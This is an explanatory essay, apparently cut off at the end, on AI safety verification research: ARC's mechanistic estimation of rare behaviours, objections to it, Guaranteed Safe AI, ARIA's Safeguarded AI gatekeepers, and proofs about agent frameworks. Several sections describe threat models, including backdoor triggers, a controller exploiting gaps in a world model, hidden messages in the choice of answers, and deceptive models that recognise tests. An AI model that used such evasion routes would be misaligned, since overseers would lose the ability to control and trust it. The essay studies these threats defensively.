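ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally likely inputs, and its structure suggests that it outputs 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Someone runs it on 100 of the inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate that the network outputs 1 on 100% of inputs. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs and still assume that half of the other 900 are 1, giving an estimate of 55%. If the network really does output 1 every time, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give the right answer.

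These explanations are for programs to use, and people may find them as incomprehensible as the weights. An explanation could trivially satisfy the three conditions by containing the answer to one question, so ARC's final version requires it to help with random questions about the network. There also has to be a way to find the explanation. Neyman proposes building it alongside the network during training, and thinks doubling the cost of training would be a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

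A method designed only to match sampling might still help measure events that sampling would miss. Neyman argues that trained networks have a great deal of structure, so a mechanistic method that does as well as sampling on every network should do much better on trained ones. This is still a hope, since nobody has yet built such methods. The conjecture is also very bold, since it implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the programs' weights, without having them play.

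### Passing distributions through a random network

ARC published its first clear success for neural networks in May 2026, with funding from the Alignment Project. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the standard kind of feed-forward network, with random weights like those a network has before training. The task is to estimate the network's average output from its known weights, without running it, when the inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

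The method approximates the distribution of the activations in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, and describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Multiplying activations by weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. The effect of a ReLU is more complicated, so the method expands the ReLU as a series of polynomials and keeps cumulants only up to some order K. The first-order cumulants after the last layer estimate the average outputs.

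A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with average 0 and variance 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

Each inner ReLU has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If that difference were Gaussian, the average of y would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because the difference is not Gaussian. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

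The approximation improves with width because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. If the outer ReLU received 256 inner terms, half added and half subtracted, the Gaussian estimate would be about 0.04% too high, compared with 17% for two terms.

Wu and colleagues prove how much computation this saves in the limit of very wide layers. If each layer has n units, one run takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to bring the average squared error down to ε². Their best method needs about n/ε², which is n times fewer. The theorem applies to any fixed number of layers, provided ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they believe it can be extended to others such as ReLU. The squared error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem does not bound the error for any particular network.

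In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the methods needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the programs for the hardware.

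The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks to output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network, the method gave estimates that were typically within 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to be as accurate. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million, although its relative error was larger there.

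The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so developers could train a network to lower them. This training could reduce the estimated probability of a dangerous behaviour before it had ever happened, whereas ordinary training corrects a behaviour only if it appears in a training example. Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

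### Trained networks and deep networks

ARC compares its result for random weights to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimator each time training adjusts the weights. Dropping the higher-order cumulants is safe when the weights are random because those cumulants are small, but training can make particular ones important. ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about which ones to track and revising that advice throughout training. It expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

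ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some of these networks are trained to take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. One with ten weights takes only two numbers, so it should output the position of the smaller. For some inputs, its output depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. A few simple geometric calculations give an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

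For a network with 32 weights, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC's analysis roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. A network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, has so far been too difficult. ARC worked out what five of its 16 units do. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step. Using the same idea, ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the 16-unit network have many connections, and the partial explanation does not yield an estimate of that network's accuracy.

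Sampling is hard to match on this network, since 10,000 runs measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has issued an open challenge to match that with a mechanistic method, which it would consider a major breakthrough. Current language models have billions of times as many weights as this network.

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, again used random networks, but deeper ones. When ARC announced the contest, it acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows". The first phase used networks 256 units wide with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 units wide with 16 layers and accepted entries until 17 October 2026.

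Contestants could use any method, including running the network, though ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a first-phase entry that scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. It used the same set of well-spread input points for every network and a faster way of multiplying matrices. This result shows that some improvement over random sampling is possible without analysing the weights, though one entry is not enough to show which approach is best.

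### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi (2025) argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that estimates of this kind are unlikely to become useful for real AI systems. Matolcsi worked at ARC for over a year, and ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

One objection is that a model's failure rate depends on facts that are not in the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in one prompt in 5,000. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about one prompt in 125 billion. If they always occur together, they coincide in one in 5,000, which is 25 million times as often. How often they coincide depends on what people write, and nobody can determine that from the weights.

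According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only needs to be as good as what the model itself "knows". If the weights encode a connection between unkind and untrue prompts, the method should find it, and otherwise the developer can do without it. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but could not find out what "knows" means here. It might mean the probability that a scheming model assigns, in its planning, to getting an opportunity to strike. But then the method would have to extract a belief that the model wants to hide, and passing distributions through the network doesn't obviously help with that. Under this standard, a developer also could not use the method to predict how often users will trigger an accidental failure, because the model probably encodes nothing about that rate.

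Matolcsi doubts that anyone could make estimates for behaviour as complicated as a language model's. One example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from the dictionary, to write at least 100 words that end with a threat to kill the user. There are too many unlikely routes to such an ending to account for. The 2024 experiments covered only a single output token. Matolcsi counts them as a negative result for ARC because the method inspired by ARC's ideas performed worse than importance sampling.

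A related worry is that some of a model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. An explanation of the model's behavior has to include such facts as assumptions, but if it could also include the assumption "this model behaves well when asked to", it would be useless for detecting deception.

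ARC has since replied that much of what it now considers central to its research came after Matolcsi's posts. Its staff now distinguish facts about the data from facts about the computation: an explanation may take simple regularities in the training data as given, but it must account for everything the network calculates from them. This makes the goal clearer and more ambitious. The 2026 theorem partly addresses the complaint about negative results, because a method that relies on ARC's ideas does beat sampling on wide random networks. It does not address the objections about trained models and real inputs, and the 432-weight network suggests that Matolcsi is right about the size of the task.

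### Whether a deceptive model could defeat the estimate

An important advantage of a purely mechanistic estimate over testing is that nobody runs the model, so there is no test for it to recognise. ARC gives this as a reason for the research, since a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by staged opportunities to misbehave. But the estimate is still a probability over some distribution of inputs, which someone has to specify.

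Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the specified inputs are conversations from 2026, even a perfect estimator would give a practically zero probability of misbehaviour. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest using a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could meet in use. The developer would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under this distribution. Catastrophe would have to be defined very strictly, because an honest model might accidentally do many odd things on such strange inputs.

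A wide distribution does not help against every trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a prime factor of RSA-2048, as in Christiano's example. If the distribution includes random numbers of the right length, the chance of drawing a factor is about one in 10^308. Even an exact estimate of this chance would be useless for training, because any tiny chance of an accidental failure would be far larger. Neyman wants an adversary that can specify distributions from which nobody can draw samples, much like Christiano's pseudo-inputs. A mechanistic estimator would not need samples, so it could in principle work with such a description. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing this, and thinks it would be very hard for an adversary even to describe realistic distributions on which a model might misbehave.

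The estimate could also be wrong about the network itself. In the example of the three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the presumption of independence gives one in 10^18. If a hidden trigger switches on all three at once, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The estimate would reflect this only if the explanation included the trigger. ARC's theorems do not cover this case because they assume random weights, and Wu and colleagues list networks chosen by an adversary as an open problem. They expect a solution to require access to the process that produced the weights, and the results on undetectable backdoors support this expectation.

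A deceptive model that arose in ordinary training would not have been built to fool an estimator. But if developers trained the model to lower its estimated risk, they might select for risks that the estimate misses. Matolcsi raises this concern, and Christiano gave the same warning about inspection tools. This could happen even if the model did not know about the estimator.

The program that defines a catastrophe could also fail. Neyman suggests building it from trusted models that investigate each output at length, but acknowledges that a smarter model could learn to fool it. To address this, ARC plans to explain why the program normally rates outputs as safe, then flag any output that gets a safe rating for an unusual reason. This requires explaining both the model and the program that checks it.

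When the model is an agent, its next input depends on its previous actions. If it searches the web or writes to people, the probability of a catastrophe depends on the results and replies it gets. The developer therefore has to specify how the world responds to the model's actions as well as which inputs it starts with, and the estimate can be no more accurate than that description of the world.

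## Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve other researchers published a proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

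The proofs about the aircraft networks related only inputs to outputs, so they could not cover collisions. A verifier with a world model can also address outcomes, without anyone having to understand the AI system. The paper argues that a good world model may be much simpler than a capable system, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The paper argues that tests cannot rule out deceptive alignment, since a deceptive system may recognise that it is being tested. Test results can also mislead without deception, because powerful AI changes the world it is used in. For example, after a self-driving car completes a million safe miles, human drivers might get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

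The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But that theory relies on measurements of materials and loads, and a world model also needs measurements. Civil engineers have an advantage here because steel and water do not react to being tested.

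### The formal definition

The paper's formal definition has four parts:

- A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number from 0 to 1.
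- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and may return a range instead of a single number.

The system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's output, V(π, m), lies in a permitted set. For example, if ψ is the probability that a power grid gets through a year without a blackout, and society demands at least 0.9999, the permitted set runs from 0.9999 to 1. The paper argues that the public should have a say in such limits, which is easier when the specification is written down for anyone to inspect.

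The world model gives a set of distributions because engineers often cannot say how likely something is. They may know that between 0 and 10 centimetres of rain will fall without knowing the odds of any particular amount. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The model can include every possibility in the range, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them.

The paper allows proofs, proven limits on the probability of failure, and estimates of such a limit that become correct if the verifier runs for long enough. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's seventeen authors, warns in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such an estimate may be wrong at any given time because the verifier may not yet have found some of the ways the system can fail. This is a serious weakness against a deceptive system, whose trigger may be among the cases not yet examined.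 The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and considers only levels 8 and above strong. A level 8 verifier at least tracks how much it has left to cover.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can do the checking, so people do not need to be able to read the proofs. An AI system that nobody trusts can write them, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

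### A gatekeeper for a water tank

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper, explains in a comment on Ammann's post that the AI system may do any calculations, but must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid.

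A gatekeeper can be very simple when one proof covers everything it will ever allow. Consider a water tank with walls 10 metres high. An AI controller decides when to open the inlet valve, and nobody knows what it is trying to achieve. The specification is that the water never rises above 9.5 m. The world model has two rules:

- if the valve is open, the level rises by at most 0.5 m in a step;
- if the valve is closed, the level does not rise.

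At the start of each step, the gatekeeper reads the level. If the level is above 9 m, the gatekeeper closes the valve. Otherwise, it carries out the controller's command.

If the tank starts at or below 9.5 m, its level will never exceed 9.5 m, because any step that begins at or below 9.5 m also ends there. If the level h is at most 9 m when a step begins, the controller may open the valve, but the level will then be at most 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 m. If h is above 9 m but no more than 9.5 m, the gatekeeper closes the valve, so the level will be at most h. Since the first step begins at or below 9.5 m, every later step does too.

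The proof uses no facts about the controller. Even if the controller behaved perfectly for a year and then tried to flood the building, the gatekeeper would still close the valve above 9 m. Knowing when it was being tested would not help the controller, because the proof covers every possible sequence of commands.

### Rain

Now suppose that a nearby roof drains into the tank, adding 0.1 m of water per step during a storm. The designers did not think of this, so it is not in the world model. A storm begins when the level is 9.5 m. The gatekeeper correctly keeps the valve closed, but the tank is full after five steps and overflows on the sixth. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank that water can enter only through the valve.

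The controller can make an overflow more likely without intending to. If its reward depends on how much water it stores, it will keep the level near 9.5 m, which leaves the least room for rain. A controller that was trying to cause a flood and knew about the roof could fill the tank to 9.5 m whenever a storm was coming. The gatekeeper stops every attack that the world model describes, but a system that knows about something the model leaves out can use it in an attack.

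The designers can add rain to the model without forecasting it by allowing it to add anything from 0 to 0.1 m per step. Both cases of the old proof now fail, so a verifier would reveal the problem before anyone built the tank. One solution is to add a drain that removes at least 0.1 m per step and have the gatekeeper close the valve and open the drain whenever the level is above 8.9 m. From 8.9 m or below, the level can reach at most 8.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 9.5 m in one step. Above 8.9 m, the drain removes at least as much water as the rain adds.

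Engineers call a model like this a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. It doesn't have to be precise, but because it is cautious, the new gatekeeper has to start closing the valve at a lower level and may waste water in dry weather. The gatekeeper also fails if a storm adds 0.2 m per step.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for the remaining doubt about a model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

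(1 − ε)^n

If a step lasts a minute and ε is one in 10,000, the formula gives about 90% for 1,000 minutes (17 hours) and 37% for 10,000 minutes (a week). Using the formula requires a trustworthy value of ε, but nobody can use a model that omits the roof to calculate the chance that the roof was forgotten. An AI system that seeks out the model's errors will also make ε larger than it was when engineers compared the model with ordinary operation.

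This can happen even if the system is not looking for errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that learns its way around a warehouse. It finds a shortcut that it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the model's data include no forklifts there. The robot prefers the shortcut because the predicted reward is high, so it heads for a place where the model is wrong. Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep track of where the model has enough data and refuse to certify routes elsewhere. This would prevent the accident, provided that the verifier can tell from the data where there are too few.

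### Backup controllers and hidden messages

The 2024 paper recommends monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong. In the tank, a reading of 9.6 m with the valve closed contradicts the original model. The reading comes four steps before the tank is full, which may be enough time to open an emergency drain. But switching a system off is not always safe. A self-driving car in traffic needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

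A reliable backup also makes the proof easier. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the cautious controller can recover. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller would be safe forever. The tank's gatekeeper is a simple example, in which the gatekeeper checks one step ahead and the cautious policy is to close the valve.

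A gatekeeper also has to consider effects unrelated to the task. A powerful system could hide a message in its choice among several correct answers, perhaps to manipulate the engineers who read them. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then communicate at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer, whereas a choice among 1,024 correct answers can carry ten bits.

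Few problems have exactly one acceptable answer. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would meet this condition, and how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message below a certain length in bits, but pointed out that nobody knows the right limit and that the time an answer takes can also carry information.

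### The difficulty of modelling biology and people

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that omissions like the rain are unavoidable because proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas harm happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed against errors in the code, but not that the rover would land safely or even that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80%. Dickson also notes that self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash, despite heavy investment in them.

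Proponents reply that they never promised certainty. Agustín Martínez Suñe points out that the specification can itself include probabilities, so the goal is a known limit on the chance of harm, not zero failures. Ammann adds that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it could put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. These replies address the demand for a perfect model, but engineers still have to know that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

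Dickson's main example is biology. He argues that to know whether a new virus is harmful, one would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get. Researchers at Google took years to map about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

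Ammann answers that precise prediction is unnecessary. One could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This would mean modelling each viral protein with each protein on the membrane, in a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious test. But it covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann concedes that the full proposal is too hard for current capabilities.

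Omohundro's version needs much less biology. A safety board lists the permitted DNA sequences, and engineers prove that the synthesis machine can make nothing else. This theorem is far more plausible because it is about a machine and a list. The proof doesn't help the board decide which sequences are safe. The 2024 paper includes both ideas. It proposes machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI agent that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson's objections are much stronger against the agent.

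People may be even harder to model. The 2024 paper doubts that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. It suggests listing a range of things that people might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose. This works when the range is narrow, but if the model of a street allows any pedestrian to step off the kerb at any moment, a car may be provably safe only at walking pace.

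Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She considers it best suited to fields that science understands well and that chaotic processes do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

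In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates assume closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but talk about all advanced AI when arguing that it is important. This seems to me the most damaging criticism, since the systems people use most are the ones Ammann excludes. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to check the model while the system is running.

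The 2024 paper gives two general replies to the problem of imperfect models. It argues that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It also argues that an AI system must predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so accurate models must be possible. But even if a dangerous AI system contains an accurate model, people may be unable to extract, understand or trust it.

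### Specifications that become targets

Even with a perfect world model, the verifier would need a definition of harm. The 2024 paper offers one based on causes. Each outcome has a value from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default value. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose the default for a patient is 0.7. A treatment that leads to 0.4 causes harm if another would have led to 0.6, even though 0.6 is also below the default. The treatment does not cause harm if no other could have done better than 0.4.

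The definition is precise, but its results depend on the default. If the default for the same patient were 0.3, the first treatment would no longer count as harmful. The paper describes the definition as a starting point and acknowledges that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

Engineers could instead specify something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Under Goodhart's law, however, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a hospital system required to keep recorded complications below a limit could meet the requirement by discouraging staff from recording them. A verifier could still correctly prove that the system met the limit. The paper concludes that specifications may need to be very accurate when the system is good at planning.

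One partial defence is that a safety specification, unlike many rewards, must be possible to satisfy completely. A controller told to store as much water as possible can always score higher by adding more, but it gains nothing further from the safety rule once the water is below 9.5 m. This reduces the pressure on the specification, but the system's other goals still put pressure on it, which is why the controller told to store water stayed so close to the limit.

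Ammann replies that engineers can specify only the conditions that a particular system must never enter, as with the water level, rather than everything people want. Other AI systems can search for cases that the specification overlooks, and outsiders can read it and object. This is reasonable for a tank or a power grid, but it doesn't provide a specification for a general assistant, whose harmful effects could take almost any form.

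### What became of the British programme

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million. The Next Web (2024) reported that the agency intended to finish with a scalable working demonstration in one domain, possibly grid balancing or supply chains. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools for world models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results to real problems. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

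In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before applications for the main award closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought most of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

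ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications. It had wanted to show that people could get the benefits of advanced AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than through a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This undermines the case for gatekeepers as a general protection, because a gatekeeper restrains only the systems that people connect to it, and anyone who can get the same capabilities without one can ignore it.

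Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, set out new aims for the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. She writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely" and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November had been a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

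The gatekeeper was supposed to limit what an AI system could do, whatever its goals, whereas a verified firewall limits what an attacker, human or AI, can do to one piece of software. The firewall can reduce the damage from a misaligned system but doesn't guarantee how that system will behave.

The new focus also avoids most of Dickson's objections, since the behaviour of software is much easier to describe exactly than that of a cell or a city. ARIA gave different reasons. It expects AI to change society sooner than it had thought, and it can get results faster in software. The programme has dropped the call that would have tested most directly whether the approach works in the physical world, but the smaller physical projects already under way will continue. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those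 chains operate.

ARIA still wants its tools to provide a common language in which engineers can describe systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. It also wants them to store certificates, which are compact objects that imply a safety property and are easier to check than to find. In the tank example, "the level is at most 9.5 m" serves as the certificate because anyone can check that each step preserves it. Nobody could write certificates by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, so ARIA hopes AI systems will find them.

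Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with world models and specifications. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann agrees that people will have to concentrate on world models and specifications. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check themselves. A checker can catch a false proof but can't detect that the world model leaves out rain, and a misaligned system that helped write the model could omit it on purpose. For this reason, Ammann opposed fully automating world models in her earlier post and wanted narrow AI systems to assist human experts instead.

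She also lists as unresolved Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the machine in front of them and not another one. She had proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware in the earlier post, but she writes in the thesis that such methods need further work.

By December 2026 ARIA was accepting cybersecurity proposals continuously and reviewing them every quarter. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, each team will build important security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break it. This is a good test of the assumptions as well as the proofs, because an attacker can exploit anything the designers left out.

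### From ad hoc fixes to definitions

In 2025 the Singapore Consensus listed world models with formal guarantees as a way to make AI safe by design, but called them hard to build and expressed doubt that such methods could yet give strong assurance about the most capable systems. It also noted that a guarantee can be useful even if it covers only part of a system, because it leaves less to control by other means. It suggested proving properties of the code that AI writes, the software around a model, and the measures that contain the model.

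The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hopes to extend what such guarantees can cover. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who also worked on removing backdoors without finding them, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. They want to define safety objectives precisely, work out which are achievable under stated assumptions, and invent mechanisms that achieve them. They also plan to study whether guarantees still hold when engineers combine several systems with people and institutions.

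RESI calls for AI safety to follow the example of cryptography. Early cipher designers patched their ciphers each time someone broke them. Later researchers defined what it means for a cipher to be secure and built ciphers that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions.

The comparison is most convincing for problems that resemble cryptography, such as checking the work of an untrusted system. Defining harm requires something like a world model because harm depends on consequences, whereas secure encryption can be defined without considering what a message says or what its reader will do with it. RESI has not yet chosen its research topics, but its suggested directions include verification, incentives and legal mechanisms.

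## Proofs about the software around the model

A rule about which files an AI agent may open needs only a correct description of software, whereas a gatekeeper for a water tank needs a correct description of rain. A language model can only produce text. When it works as an agent, an ordinary program called the agentic framework turns that text into a request, such as "open this file", and carries it out. Programmers write this framework line by line and can read it, so it is much easier to prove things about than a model's billions of weights.

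Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that one such framework, PocketFlow, keeps to a safety policy whatever the model requests. PocketFlow is only about 100 lines long. Under the policy, the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Moon and Varshney compare this guarantee to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

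### A model that may request anything

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof represents the AI model as an empty procedure and assumes only that it returns a value of the type "Action", which lists the four kinds of request that PocketFlow accepts. The proof therefore has to hold for every value of that type, including requests that no real model would make.

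Suppose the approved tools are a calculator and a dictionary. The model may request a tool by any name, but the framework makes the call only if that name is on the approved list. Otherwise it does nothing. If the log of past calls contained only approved tools before the request, it therefore still does afterwards. Because the log starts empty, it can never contain a call to any other tool.

As with the tank's gatekeeper, the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including any that a deceptive model might plan.

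### From the policy to running code

Real frameworks keep track of much more than a log of calls, and a proof about all of it at once would be hard to write and to read. Moon and Varshney therefore describe the framework twice. An abstract machine keeps only what the policy mentions, such as the tools called and the number of steps. A concrete machine also has the bookkeeping of the actual program. In both, a policy is a condition

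Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state s before a step, the action a that the model requests, the event e that the software actually produces, and the state s′ afterwards. If the software rejects a request, e is an event with no effect. The policy therefore restricts what the software does, as well as what it writes in its log.

Dafny first checks that the abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions. It then checks three facts that link the two machines:

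1. Their starting states correspond.
2. Whenever their states correspond and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a matching step in response to the same action, and their new states correspond too.
3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

The first two facts imply that the abstract machine can follow any run of the concrete machine step by step, using the same actions. Every step of the abstract run obeys the abstract policy, so the third fact implies that every step of the concrete run obeys the concrete policy. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a refinement proof.

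In the last step, Dafny checks that the executable code matches the concrete machine, then translates the code into Python. Moon and Varshney also ran the Python version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted events.

Two Claude models wrote the specification and the proof. An AI system that can see the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does, so the safety property was written using only the framework's interface and a template. The result had to pass three checks. It had to be valid Dafny. The proof had to fail when the researchers' program removed its substance, because a specification that can be proved with an empty proof places no requirement on the code. The proof also had to fail when an AI system inserted a plausible mistake. All four runs, on two example agents, passed these checks, and Dafny needed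 at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

### What the guarantee rests on

The theorem doesn't depend on the model's training or motives, but it does depend on the following assumptions:

- Every effect that the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework's typed actions and appears in the proof as an event.
- The policy forbids everything that the developers meant to forbid.
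- The concrete machine describes the running program accurately, although it leaves out timing, hardware, and several processes running at once.
- Dafny's verifier and its translation into Python are correct.
- The small piece of code that reads the model's text always delivers a value of the type Action.

The assumption about effects, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is the most demanding. Dafny can't establish it by examining the framework, because it also concerns the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts a program from a lower layer of the system, but engineers usually audit sandboxes rather than prove anything about them.

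The theorem's value also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", the proof establishes little about what the agent can do. Many developers want agents that run arbitrary code, so they would have to give up some usefulness to get a strong guarantee. Nobody knows yet how well the method works for frameworks with dozens of kinds of action, but Moon and Varshney plan to try it on those next.

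They also claim that no method that acts on the AI model itself can give a guarantee covering every case. This is too broad, since the proofs about the aircraft networks covered every case within whole regions of flight situations. But it is true of the methods now available for language models.

### The falling cost of proofs

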